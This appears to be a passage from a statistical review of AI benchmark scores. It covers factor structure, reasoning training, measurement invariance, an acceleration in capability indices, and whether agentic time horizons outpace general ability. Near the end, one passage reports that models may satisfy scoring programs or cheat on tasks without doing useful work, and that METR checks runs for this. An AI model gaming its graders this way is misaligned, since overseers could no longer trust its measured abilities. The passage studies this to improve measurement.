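*Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) compares VisFactor, a set of visual tests, with 13 existing benchmarks. VisFactor's overall score correlates at 0.93 with VisualPuzzles, a test of visual reasoning, and at 0.81 with MMMU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. Its overall correlation with OCRBench-v2, a test of reading text in images, is low, but one group of its subtests correlates with that benchmark at 0.93. This suggests that the tests measure more than one visual ability. However, none of these correlations controls for the general factor, and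 the highest correlation among many pairs of subtests and benchmarks will be high partly by chance.

*What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) separately tests the abilities that a single problem requires. In one version of a geometry problem, the model only has to read information from the diagram, such as the size of a marked angle. In another, a full description in words replaces the diagram, so the model only has to reason. The original problem requires both. If a model passes these two versions but fails the original, the paper classifies the failure as specific to combining images with reasoning.

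Noise can also produce such failures. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of perceiving a diagram correctly and a 90% chance of reasoning correctly, and has no trouble combining the two skills. It passes both separate tests 81% of the time and fails the original problem 19% of the time, so if the attempts are independent, about 15% of problems will look like failures to combine them. Only a rate well above this would show a separate weakness, and running each version several times would give a better estimate of the expected rate.

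Video is harder to assess with existing score tables. Video-MME is the only benchmark dedicated to video among the 38 that Ho and colleagues used. A model that does better than predicted on it might be good at following events over time, at recognising objects in single frames, or just at Video-MME. Separating these explanations would take at least two more video benchmarks and versions of their questions that show only still frames.

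## Reasoning training and the separation of mathematics and coding from knowledge

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and other leading developers soon released similar models. They trained these models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a problem many times, the program marks each attempt, and training makes the reasoning in successful attempts more likely. In use, the model can write thousands of words of working before its answer.

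Both changes should raise scores in mathematics and coding more than scores in factual recall. A model can check a calculation or a program and fix its mistakes, but if it never learned when a minor treaty was signed, it can't work out the date by thinking longer. Thinking longer can still help it retrieve a half-remembered fact or rule out wrong options.

### How the effect would appear, or stay hidden

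Suppose a table has six mathematics and coding benchmarks and six knowledge benchmarks. Each score is the sum of a general ability with a standard deviation of 1 and a benchmark-specific part with a standard deviation of 0.5, so any two benchmarks correlate at 0.80. Half of the models then get reasoning training, which adds 2 to their mathematics and coding scores and nothing to their knowledge scores.

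| Models in the table | Correlation within mathematics and coding | Correlation between the two groups | Second eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one kind of model | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Both kinds, equal in general ability | 0.89 | 0.60 | 1.64 |
| Both kinds, reasoning models 1.2 higher in general ability | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The second row shows the expected contrast between the groups. The third row is more realistic because reasoning models are also newer and better in general. General ability and reasoning training then rise together, so the general factor accounts for most of the effect of training. In a table of 12 benchmarks and 96 rows, Zhu's parallel analysis required a second eigenvalue above 1.57. With that threshold, it would detect the contrast in the second row but miss it in the third, although training has the same effect on scores in both.

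A table that contains only reasoning models cannot show whether reasoning training separates mathematics and coding from knowledge, because every model in it has had that training. Most frontier models released in 2026 reason before answering, so comparing only recent models would hide the effect.

Reasoning training could also change the loadings. If it helps strong models more than weak ones, mathematics scores will rise more steeply with general ability among reasoning models than among other models.

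### What tables with reasoning models show

Zhu used a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests every model with the same software. The leaderboard lists each reasoning setting of a model as a separate row. The first eigenvalue was 9.53 out of a total of 12 and the second was 0.91, so Zhu kept one factor. Separate factors for academic knowledge and hard reasoning appeared only when Zhu forced a three-factor solution, and those two factors still correlated at 0.72.

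This result is equally consistent with the third row of the example and with reasoning training raising all scores equally. Only 2.47 of the total remained after the first factor, and a second factor would have needed nearly two-thirds of that to pass the threshold. Held-out prediction is a more sensitive test. When Zhu used a linear method, three factors predicted seven of the eight academic and technical benchmarks better than a plain average did. The average reduction in squared error was small, at 0.048 on scores with a variance of 1, and it doesn't show that the extra structure comes from reasoning training.

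When Zhu kept one row per base model instead of one per reasoning setting, the first factor's share of the common variance rose from 74.5% to 90.2%. That change removed only seven of the table's 96 rows, so the share is probably too unstable to show that the different settings had been supplying a second dimension.

The loadings in Haznitrama and colleagues' one-factor analysis of 156 models don't separate mathematics and coding from knowledge either. Two coding tests, LiveCodeBench and SciCode, load at 0.93 and 0.92, and the mathematics competition AIME 2025 loads at 0.87. Among the tests that need more knowledge, GPQA Diamond loads at 0.94, MMLU-Pro at 0.83 and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, at 0.77. However, none of the ten benchmarks tests only recall, so the analysis can't show whether recall is falling behind. Many GPQA Diamond questions, for example, take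 several steps to solve, so reasoning training should raise those scores too.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) measured knowledge and reasoning separately, using one set of factual questions and one set of multi-step questions for each of eight scientific tasks. Estimated knowledge and reasoning mostly rose together. The main exception was retrosynthesis (planning how to make a molecule from simpler ones), where models reasoned much better than their factual knowledge would suggest. But the study tested only three models, so it mostly compares scientific tasks and provides little evidence about whether models specialise.

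### Before and after reasoning models

Krakauer's analysis by period seems to show the predicted change. The first component's share of the variance fell from its peak of 92% to 64% after September 2024. Krakauer suggests that a second factor had emerged, which separates "depth of search" (MATH and GPQA) from "breadth of recall" (MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval).

But the later period has only four models, and its reported second eigenvalue of 1.88 is too high. The eigenvalues of four standardised benchmarks must add up to 4, and the first component, with 64% of the variance, accounts for 2.56, which leaves at most 1.44 for the second. Krakauer's formulas divide by the number of models in one step and by one less in the next, which inflates every eigenvalue by a third when there are four models. Correcting this gives a second eigenvalue of 1.41. That is unremarkable, because four models can differ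 from their average in only three directions, so the three nonzero eigenvalues average 1.33 even in random data. The analysis also didn't include GPQA, so the benchmark's place on the "search" side must come from elsewhere.

In the larger table of 19 models and five benchmarks, the second component has GSM8K (school arithmetic) and HumanEval (coding) at one end, MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (graduate science) at the other, and MMLU near the middle. This differs from the predicted contrast. Zeng and Papailiopoulos' second factor also has coding and competition mathematics at opposite ends. The contrast in Krakauer's table could reflect difficulty, since GSM8K and HumanEval are much easier than MATH and GPQA Diamond, and the analysis used percentages without a logit transform.

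Krakauer also removed the first component and found that the ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24, with seven of them negative. This is weak evidence of specialisation, because removing the first component from a table of five benchmarks produces an average of about −0.25 by itself. The positive correlations between MATH and GPQA Diamond (0.59) and between GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53) are more informative.

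The link between MATH and GPQA Diamond predates reasoning models. Among models from March 2023 to March 2024, the two benchmarks' residuals correlated at 0.92. In the next six months, still before o1-preview, the correlation fell to 0.13. With only seven models in each period, the 95% intervals are roughly 0.54 to 0.99 and −0.69 to 0.80 respectively, so the fall may be chance. Ruan and colleagues' second component, which emphasised mathematics and coding, also came from models without reasoning training. Reasoning training therefore cannot explain these earlier patterns.

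When Krakauer added models to the four-benchmark table one at a time, the first component's share of the variance peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%, so the arrival of reasoning models barely reduced it. For the five-benchmark table, Krakauer reports that the effective number of dimensions rose from 1.3 to 1.9 as reasoning models arrived. That rise is doubtful, because the same paper gives 1.23 for all 19 models, and its eigenvalues give the same number.

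### The same model with and without thinking

Comparing one model at two reasoning settings avoids most of these problems, because the developer, the release date and the underlying knowledge stay the same. Li and colleagues made this comparison with science questions. GPT-5 gained much more from high reasoning effort on questions chosen because they needed more reasoning than it did on the full set.

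Reasoning doesn't always improve scores, even on reasoning tasks. Haznitrama and colleagues tested four models with and without reasoning on Raven's matrices, puzzles that require finding the rule behind a grid of patterns. On a text version with eight answer options, the models did significantly better without reasoning (p = 0.021). Results were mixed when the models had to write their own answers or the puzzles were given as images. The researchers think long reasoning made the wrong options more distracting. They had also seen Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast reach their output limits on these puzzles, so unfinished answers may account for some of the difference.

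Neither experiment compares mathematics, coding and recall directly. The Artificial Analysis leaderboard could support such a comparison, since by Zhu's count it has scores on nine benchmarks for 409 combinations of model and reasoning setting. An analyst could subtract each model's scores without thinking from its scores with thinking and compare the average gain on each benchmark. This would measure only the effect of thinking time. Measuring the effect of the training would require access to the model before and after reinforcement learning, which outsiders usually don't have for commercial models.

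### Does one scale mean the same for both kinds of model?

Using a single index means assuming that benchmarks work the same way for every model, a property psychologists call measurement invariance. For a single test item, *Differential Item Functioning* (2026) defines it as people with the same ability having the same chance of each response, whichever group they belong to. One group can still have a higher average, so reasoning models may score higher on every benchmark without violating invariance, as long as their scores match those of other models with the same general ability.

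*A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (2026) warns that if invariance fails, differences between groups may come from the measurement instead of the ability. The ECI assumes invariance, since it gives each benchmark one slope and one difficulty for all models. If a mathematics benchmark has a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 150, but reasoning models with a general level of 150 score 62% on it instead of the predicted 50%, its difficulty for them is effectively 145. An index fitted to many such benchmarks would overstate the reasoning models' general level by up to 5 points.

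To test invariance, the analyst lets each group $g$ have its own version of the one-factor model:

$$x_{ij} = \tau_j^{(g)} + \lambda_j^{(g)} f_i + u_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$, after a logit transform if necessary. The intercept $\tau_j^{(g)}$ is the expected score of a model at zero on the factor, and $\lambda_j^{(g)}$ is the loading. The analyst then fits three versions in turn:

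1. **Separate fits.** Reasoning models and other models each get their own loadings and intercepts. If one factor doesn't fit one of the groups, the test stops here.
2. **Equal loadings.** The loadings must be the same in both groups, but the intercepts can differ. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI models tests designed for people, calls this weaker form metric invariance. If the fit gets much worse, a step up in general ability is worth a different number of points in each group.
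3. **Equal loadings and intercepts.** If only this version fits badly, reasoning models have a constant advantage or disadvantage on some benchmarks compared with other models of the same general level.

With 12 benchmarks, requiring equal loadings removes 11 free parameters. If the loadings are equal, the usual chi-square measure of misfit rises by about 11 on average, and by more than 19.7 only 5% of the time. This calculation assumes large samples and independent rows, so two settings of the same model should not be treated as unrelated models.

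The analyst must also standardise the scores across all models together. If general ability has a standard deviation of 1 among non-reasoning models and 0.5 among reasoning models, standardising each group separately would give the benchmarks in the earlier example loadings of 0.89 for non-reasoning models and 0.71 for reasoning models. The loadings would differ only because general ability varies more widely in one group than in the other.

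The analyst has to choose some benchmarks as anchors and assume that they work the same way in both groups. Suppose the reasoning models' lead is 20 points larger in mathematics than in knowledge. The analyst would report this as a 20-point advantage in mathematics if the knowledge benchmarks were the anchors, or as a 20-point disadvantage in knowledge if the mathematics benchmarks were. Because the scores are the same either way, the analyst needs other evidence to justify the choice of anchors, such as evidence that reasoning training leaves recall unchanged.

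Sorting models into groups is also difficult, because many can answer with or without thinking and developers rarely describe in full how they train them. Latent-class methods instead estimate the groups from the scores, but these groups may not match any known difference in training.

Violations can be large in AI benchmarks. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* tested for them by grouping results by question language. On MGSM, 48.3% of the questions worked significantly differently from their English versions, as did 31.8% on MMLU. Across both benchmarks, the average shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points. Translation changes the questions themselves, so these results don't predict how much reasoning training would shift a benchmark, but they show that a common scale can't be assumed.

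### The April 2024 break

Ho and colleagues looked for an acceleration in their capability scores, the basis of the ECI. A straight line fitted to the best models' scores up to the start of September 2024 slightly underestimated the best scores over the following year. They chose this date as the hardest case because reasoning models were just arriving, and every model that advanced the frontier afterwards was a reasoning model.

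They then fitted a line with one bend and estimated the bend's position from the data. The bend came in April 2024, when the pace rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95. This is just below the doubling they had set as the threshold for an acceleration. Including the sparser data from before 2023 reduced the ratio to about 1.7 and moved the bend to mid-2024.

The bend in April 2024 came five months before o1-preview, but this doesn't rule out reasoning training as the cause, because a bent line is a poor way to date a sudden jump. If scores rise steadily, jump once and then continue at the old pace, the best-fitting bend comes before the jump, because the steeper line has to start early to reach the higher scores. With evenly spaced data and a long enough earlier period, the bend comes before the jump by half the length of the period after it. The data ran for about a year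 after o1-preview, so a jump in September 2024 would put the bend in about March.

The size of the change is also roughly consistent with a jump from reasoning training. In this calculation, a jump of 0.38 units would raise the fitted slope from 0.352 to 0.689. Ho and colleagues estimate a capability of 1.81 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 and 2.16 for o1-mini, a small reasoning model released that September, at high effort. The gap is 0.35, and about 0.09 of it would be expected from three months of progress at the old pace. Capability rose by another 0.49 in the 11 months from o1-mini to GPT-5, which is also faster than before, so a jump isn't the whole explanation. The April date is therefore compatible with a large contribution from reasoning training.

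There may also have been no acceleration. When Ho and colleagues ran their method on synthetic data with a constant pace of progress, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. Even if the method caught every real acceleration, a positive result would raise a prior probability of acceleration of 50% to only 72%. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study.

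If the acceleration is real, models may have improved faster at everything, or mainly at mathematics and coding, which probably have a large weight in the index. Of the five benchmarks in Ho and colleagues' table that Epoch AI ran itself, three test mathematics, one coding and one science. The clearest test of factual recall in the table, TriviaQA, dates from 2017.

The index behaves roughly like a weighted average, so it is possible to work out what the second explanation requires. If mathematics and coding have a share $w$ of the weight and speed up by a factor $m$, while everything else continues at the old pace, the index speeds up by

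$$1 + w(m-1)$$

If mathematics and coding made up half of the weight, those skills would have to improve 2.9 times as fast as before to produce the observed 1.95-fold acceleration. If they made up three-quarters, 2.3 times would be enough. Neither figure is implausible for skills that developers had just begun to train directly.

Growth in METR's time horizon may have sped up by about 1.75 times in 2024, but this doesn't settle the question. The tasks are mostly in software, so both explanations predict faster growth.

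The explanations make different predictions about factual recall. On Ho and colleagues' scale, o1-mini at high effort scores 2.16, slightly above the 2.09 of GPT-4.5, a much larger model without reasoning training. If reasoning training raises general ability, o1-mini should also match GPT-4.5 on questions about obscure facts. A broader test would apply the Math ECI's method to recall benchmarks, using models from before and after September 2024, to check whether the pace of improvement changed there too.

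## Whether agentic and long-task scores grow faster than the general factor

An agentic benchmark gives a model a goal, a set of tools and an environment that changes as the model acts. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, the model must fix a bug in a real software project, which can mean running tests and revising a first attempt. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) describes agentic capabilities as planning, using tools and working independently towards a goal for a long time.

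Scores on agentic and long-task benchmarks correlate strongly with the general factor, but they could still be rising at a different pace. If they are rising faster, an index built mostly from short questions understates progress on long tasks.

### Why persistence might be a separate skill

Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and never fixes its mistakes succeeds 37% of the time. A second model that makes mistakes just as often but fixes half of them succeeds 61% of the time. Both models score 99% on one-step questions that give them no chance to check the result.

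Short benchmarks rarely test error recovery. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) lists the skills that 23 benchmarks require. All four agentic benchmarks require error recovery, but only two of the other 19 do (DebugBench and LiveCodeBench, both about programming). A general factor extracted from the remaining 17 could therefore miss the skill almost entirely. Models also seem to have improved at it. Infobae's *La revolución de los modelos de lenguaje pone a prueba los límites* (2025), which draws on an interview with METR researcher Megan Kinniment, reports that models have become better at changing strategy when a solution fails.

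However, long-task scores can rise quickly without improvement in a separate skill. If the first model starts getting 99.5% of steps right, its success on the 100-step task also rises from 37% to 61%, while its score on one-step questions rises by only half a point. A steep rise in agentic scores could therefore come from either a separate skill or higher accuracy on each step.

### Why a high loading does not settle growth

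A loading is a correlation, so it doesn't measure how fast each column of scores rises. Suppose a general index and an agentic index both start at 100, and the general index rises 15 points a year while the agentic index rises 20. After four years they reach 160 and 180. With one model a year, the two columns correlate at exactly 1, although the gap between them widens by 5 points every year. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 3 points to both indices lowers the correlation only to about 0.985.

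Suppose the agentic index rises 20 points a year and the general index rises 15. The 5-point difference is meaningful only if the two indices share a unit, because an analyst could make the agentic index rise 40 points a year by doubling every value. Analysts can set a common unit by comparing models released at about the same time. If models that differ by 15 points on the general index also differ by 15 on the agentic index, a 15-point rise in the general index should come with a 15-point rise in the agentic index, and the other 5 points are extra growth. But if those models differ by 20 points on the agentic index, that index is more sensitive to general ability, and there is no extra growth.

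### How common methods hide the difference

Standardising the columns removes the difference in growth. In the example, the agentic index has a standard deviation one-third larger than the general index, so dividing each column by its own standard deviation makes the two identical. Standardising each year separately removes all growth, because it sets every column's average to zero in every year. The share of variance that the first component explains doesn't show whether agentic scores grow faster either. In Zhu's table it was 79.4%, which is compatible with agentic scores growing at the general pace or much faster.

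Epoch AI's domain-specific indices look better suited to the question, but none is specific to agentic tasks. Epoch AI also warns that the indices can't show long-run differences between domains, because it scales them all to rise at the same pace as the general index.

Two steps in the calculation have this effect. The first is taking the benchmarks' slopes from the general fit. Suppose agentic ability rises 20 points a year, general ability rises 15, and an agentic benchmark has a slope of 0.10 on agentic ability. The logit of its score then rises by 2.0 a year. The general fit attributes this rise to only 15 points of capability growth, so it gives the benchmark a slope of about 0.133. When the analyst uses that slope to convert the scores back into capability, the result is 15 points a year instead of 20.

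The second step, rescaling to the two anchor models, removes any extra growth between them that the first step left.

The indices can still show a one-off jump, or a model family whose performance in a domain rises from below its general level to above it.

### A procedure with a fixed anchor

To measure extra growth, an analyst has to fix the scale before the growth happens:

1. **Fit the benchmarks on an anchor period.** Use only models from that period, with one capability number each, to estimate every benchmark's difficulty and slope. Include small and large models, because the differences between them set the common unit.
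2. **Keep the tests that span both periods.** A test qualifies if it separates models in the anchor period and later, and if its questions, scoring and software have stayed the same.
3. **Estimate two capabilities per model.** With difficulties and slopes fixed, estimate model $i$'s general capability $G_i$ from the non-agentic tests and its agentic capability $A_i$ from the agentic ones. The agentic residual is $d_i = A_i - G_i$.
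4. **Regress the residual on release date.** In $d_i = a + b\,t_i + e_i$, where $t_i$ is the date in years, the slope $b$ is the extra growth in points a year. In the example it is 5.
5. **Bootstrap by model family.** Draw whole families at random with replacement, repeat the calculation many times, and use the spread of $b$ as its uncertainty.

The anchor period should be short, or the fit will absorb the trend into the slopes, as the domain indices do. But a short period has few models, so the slopes are uncertain, and errors in them can look like growth. If an agentic benchmark's true slope is 0.12 and the anchor fit gives 0.10, a real rise of 15 points a year looks like 18, which adds 3 points of false growth. The analyst should therefore refit the anchor in each bootstrap sample.

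The assumed shape of the curve also affects measured growth. If success depends on getting every step right, going from 10% to 50% on a long task requires a 3.3-fold cut in the error rate per step, while going from 50% to 90% requires a 6.6-fold cut. A logistic curve treats the two gains as equal, so an analyst who fits one while agentic scores are low will underestimate later agentic progress.

Resampling whole families matters because models from one family share much of their training and so are not independent observations. Families can also create a false trend. Suppose one family is always 6 points better at agentic tasks than its general level predicts, and all its models come from the second half of the data. The regression will then show growth even if no family has changed. This is a practical concern because Claude models are strong in agentic tasks. Giving each family its own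 intercept removes the problem, but then only families with models in both periods help to estimate the trend.

The choice of anchor period can also affect the answer. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays METR's caution that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. An analyst should check whether the extra growth remains with a different anchor period.

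### What data this needs

If residuals scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 5 points, and release dates are spread evenly over two years, 20 independent models give a standard error of about 1.9 points a year. A sample of that size is enough to detect extra growth of 5 points a year but not 2. Detecting 2 would take about 75 independent models, more than have been tested under uniform conditions on most agentic benchmarks.

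The comparison also needs several non-agentic tests, because their scores rise at different speeds. According to Bengio and colleagues, the leading score in 2025 rose from about 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam and from about 10% to 25% on FrontierMath, while the leading score on GPQA Diamond rose from about 75% in December 2024 to 85%. On the logit scale, these gains are 1.85, 1.10 and 0.64 respectively. Scores on an agentic benchmark could easily rise faster than scores on one of these tests and slower than scores on another.

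METR's task suite is the best current candidate for the agentic scores in this comparison. In version 1.1, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take humans at least eight hours from 14 to 31 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. Retesting old models links the two versions; without that link, a change in the tasks could be mistaken for a change in the models. METR also altered or removed tasks that had confusing instructions, scoring errors or an easy way to cheat.

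The suite's weakness is its upper limit. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described version 1.1 as nearly saturated. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, published in November, adds tasks that take humans far longer, according to Newsroom America. Running several 2025 models on those tasks would extend the comparison.

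OSWorld and WebArena, which test whether a model can operate a computer or a website, would add a different kind of agentic work. SWE-bench Verified covers many older models, but the analyst would need to rerun them all with the same software and drop problems with faulty tests.

### METR's comparison across domains

The broadest published comparison of growth rates is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025). It estimates how long tasks in existing benchmarks take people and calculates each model's 50% time horizon from public scores.

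Time horizons for software, science questions and mathematics contests were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. The horizon on METR's own agentic suite doubled about every four months, in the middle of that range. The horizon on Mock AIME, a non-agentic mathematics test, doubled faster, in about three months. If agentic ability had been growing faster than everything else, METR's suite should have had the shortest doubling time.

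On OSWorld and WebArena, horizons were about 50 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. A factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, or nearly two years of progress at four months per doubling. In the regression above, a constant gap like this would change the intercept $a$ and leave the slope $b$ at zero. Self-driving also involves many decisions in a changing environment, but its horizon grew slowest, doubling about every 20 months. That figure comes from Tesla's driving system, which is not a language model, so it is weak evidence about the general factor in language-model scores.

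METR calls the individual results noisy, and the computer-use figures are particularly uncertain. For benchmarks that report only an overall score, METR had to assume how strongly success depends on task length. It assumed that the logit of success falls by 0.6 each time task length doubles. If all tasks were the same length, a rise in score from 20% to 60% would count as three doublings of the horizon with a value of 0.6, but only one and a half with 1.2. On LiveCodeBench the true value was much higher than 0.6, and the approximation exaggerated growth.

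Some of the human completion times were also rough estimates. For Mock AIME, METR assumed how test-takers would divide a three-hour exam among 15 questions. The comparison with mathematics therefore can't rule out a modest difference in growth.

In the 2026 version of its frontier model tracker, METR still cites the comparison and says that other domains show similar exponential trends at very different levels. The comparison covers only models up to mid-2025.

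### Evidence from 2026

Comparing the ECI with the time horizon gives a rough test on newer models. At the launch-time rate of about 5 ECI points per doubling of the horizon, general progress of 15 points a year corresponds to a doubling time of four months, and the example's 20 agentic points a year correspond to three months. METR's January 2026 estimates gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, which would suggest extra agentic growth. METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that March, and later accounts give a doubling time of about four months, which would suggest no extra growth.

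The number of ECI points per doubling of the time horizon has also held steady. In November 2026 Naam still put it at about five, whereas it would have fallen to 3.75 if horizons were outpacing the index as in the example. This is only weak evidence against faster agentic growth, because the earlier figure and Naam's are both rules of thumb, Naam's is for the 80% horizon, and the two sets of models overlap.

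The best models' time horizons are too uncertain to show whether they are growing faster than the general factor. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 has an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the recent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or about 18 ECI points, which is more than a year of general progress in the example. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that METR often has to guess how long the longest tasks take people instead of measuring it.

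Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same gain in ability either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore requires a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

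This makes recent progress more impressive. By Lee's figures, horizons grew from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, doubling every 6.3 months, mostly across the easy stretch. They then reached 12 hours in February 2026, doubling every 3.4 months, or every 4.7 months using the lower end of the interval for the 12-hour estimate. Growth in agentic ability therefore probably sped up. But growth in the ECI also sped up in 2024, so the acceleration may be general.

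Progress on non-agentic work seems to have accelerated too. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a time horizon of 15 to 40 minutes when it has to answer without writing out its reasoning. That would mark a significant increase in the rate of progress on this measure. An acceleration that also appears without tools or long sequences of actions is hard to attribute to persistence. The four-axis model's agentic axis also seems to accelerate with the latest releases, but that model assumes that each release in a series probably improves on the last.

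#### Tasks inside an AI company

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents succeed at tasks from OpenAI's own researchers. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. In logits, the rate rose slightly more on the longer tasks, by 1.28 compared with 1.05.

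A logistic curve fitted to the two points for each month, with each group placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled every five months, which is close to METR's figure. On the same curves, the 80% horizon barely grew, from about 13 minutes to 16. Naam also reports an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI's tasks, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Both calculated horizons extrapolate to tasks shorter than two hours, and the 80% figure is less reliable. Still, the same data can support a claim of fast growth at one success rate and slow growth at another.

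Researchers can give agents different tasks as the agents improve, so changes in these results can partly reflect changes in the tasks. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If a tenth of all tasks shifted from writing that code to monitoring training runs, the overall success rate would rise by about 5 points with no change in the models.

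#### Predicting agentic scores from short questions

Song and colleagues' results suggest that agentic scores add little information beyond non-agentic scores. They selected questions from the 19 non-agentic benchmarks and used them to predict 14 models' scores on the four agentic ones. Their predictions for models left out of the fit had an average error below 4 percentage points. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, an error of 4 points near a score of 50% equals only 1.6 ECI points.

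But they chose questions whose results tracked the agentic scores, so the selected set may emphasise the skills agentic tasks need. They also left out one model at a time, so newer models usually helped to predict older ones. A forward test would fit the prediction on old models and apply it to new ones. If its predictions were consistently too low, the agentic residual would have grown. Ruan and colleagues' forecasts were slightly too low for the strongest fifth of models on AgentBench, which suggests faster agentic growth, but this evidence comes from one benchmark and old models.

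Agentic scores have risen quickly, but no published analysis shows that they have risen faster than the general factor predicts. The uncertainty is large enough to hide a difference of a few points a year.

### Explanations other than a new skill

If an anchored analysis did find a growing agentic residual, better scaffolds could be the reason. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its actions. METR chooses one for each model after trying it on a small set of tasks. Epoch AI notes that most of the earlier models ran in the same scaffold, with slight changes for o1 and o1-preview.

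Researchers can separate the effect of a better model from that of a better scaffold by running an old and a new model in both an old and a new scaffold. Suppose the old model scores 30% in the old scaffold and 40% in the new one, while the new model scores 50% and 65%. The total gain is 1.47 logits, of which the scaffold accounts for 0.44 if measured with the old model or 0.62 with the new one. The scaffold may add more with the new model because that model is better at using tools.

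Larger token budgets let a model try more approaches before it has to stop. Kinniment said in an interview that extra tokens help only up to a point. METR says it gave models enough tokens for their performance to level off, so budgets are a more serious concern for public leaderboards than for METR's own suite. Larger budgets may also have contributed to the gains at OpenAI, where the median researcher's daily use of agents reached $2,400 at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. Some of that increase probably came from running more tasks rather than longer attempts. Plotting each model's score against its token use would show how much of a gain remains at equal budgets.

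Targeted training is harder to separate from a new skill, because models acquire skills through training. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easy to raise scores on them with reinforcement learning. The distinction depends on whether the gains transfer to other kinds of task. If training on software bugs also helps a model recover from mistakes while planning a trip or running an experiment, persistence is a reasonable name for what it learned, but if only software scores rise, the residual reflects practice with one kind of task.

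Scoring can also overstate agents' abilities. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* emphasises limitations that METR acknowledges: a program scores every task, no task involves other agents, and few tasks penalise mistakes. METR reports that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Easy scoring by itself raises scores without making them grow faster, but it would exaggerate growth if newer models were better at satisfying the scoring program without doing useful work. METR uses language models, keyword searches and human reviewers to check runs for such cheating, but a solution can pass the tests without cheating and still be poor work.

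Researchers could test whether the gap is widening by judging old and new models' solutions to the same tasks with both methods. In METR's November update, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One round of results can't show a trend, but repeating the update's judgment tasks with later models would show whether agentic progress extends to work that a program can't check.

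## Developers and shared training recipes as an explanation of factors

A residual factor for agentic tasks could mean that models differ in a skill such as persistence. It could also mean that one company's models do well on agentic tasks and the table contains many of them. Factor analysis can't easily separate these explanations because it treats each model as independent evidence, even though AI models are related to one another.

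Many entries on public leaderboards are fine-tuned copies, compressed versions or merges (combinations of several models' weights) of a few base models. *AI Cartography* calls the resulting double counting pseudo-replication. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which may belong to another company. Most developers also train on much of the same internet text. A company with many coding customers is likely to push every model it releases toward coding.

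### How many independent models a table holds

Suppose a table has 100 models in 10 families of 10, and the scores of two models from the same family correlate at 0.8. For $n$ models in families of size $m$, with a within-family correlation of $\rho$, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

The effective number of models here is 100/8.2, or about 12, so the table gives the average score only as precisely as 12 unrelated models would. Adding 90 more models to each family would raise the effective number only to 12.5, whereas 20 models from 20 different families would count as 20.

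The formula applies to averages. For the correlation between two unrelated benchmarks, the 0.8 has to be squared, which makes the 100 models equivalent to about 15 independent ones. Two unrelated benchmarks would correlate beyond ±0.20 only 5% of the time with 100 independent models, but with 15 that threshold rises to ±0.51. Parallel analysis on all 100 rows uses the cutoff for 100 independent models, so it tends to keep too many factors.

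One company that supplies many of the models can produce a factor by itself. For example, a table might contain five agentic and five vision benchmarks whose residuals are uncorrelated within every company and have a standard deviation of 1. One company supplies a fifth of the models, and its residuals are on average 1.5 higher than other companies' on every agentic benchmark and 1.5 lower on every vision benchmark. Across all models, residuals then correlate at 0.26 between benchmarks of the same kind and −0.26 between benchmarks of different kinds. The largest component has an eigenvalue of 3.4 out of 10, which parallel analysis with 100 models would keep. The factor disappears if the analyst removes that company's models.

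### The component that looked like Claude

Greg Burnham may have found a factor of this kind in the data behind the ECI, which he analysed in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. He kept benchmarks created in 2023 or later and took each model's highest scores across its reasoning settings. He then applied a logit transform, filled in missing scores from the five most similar models and extracted principal components.

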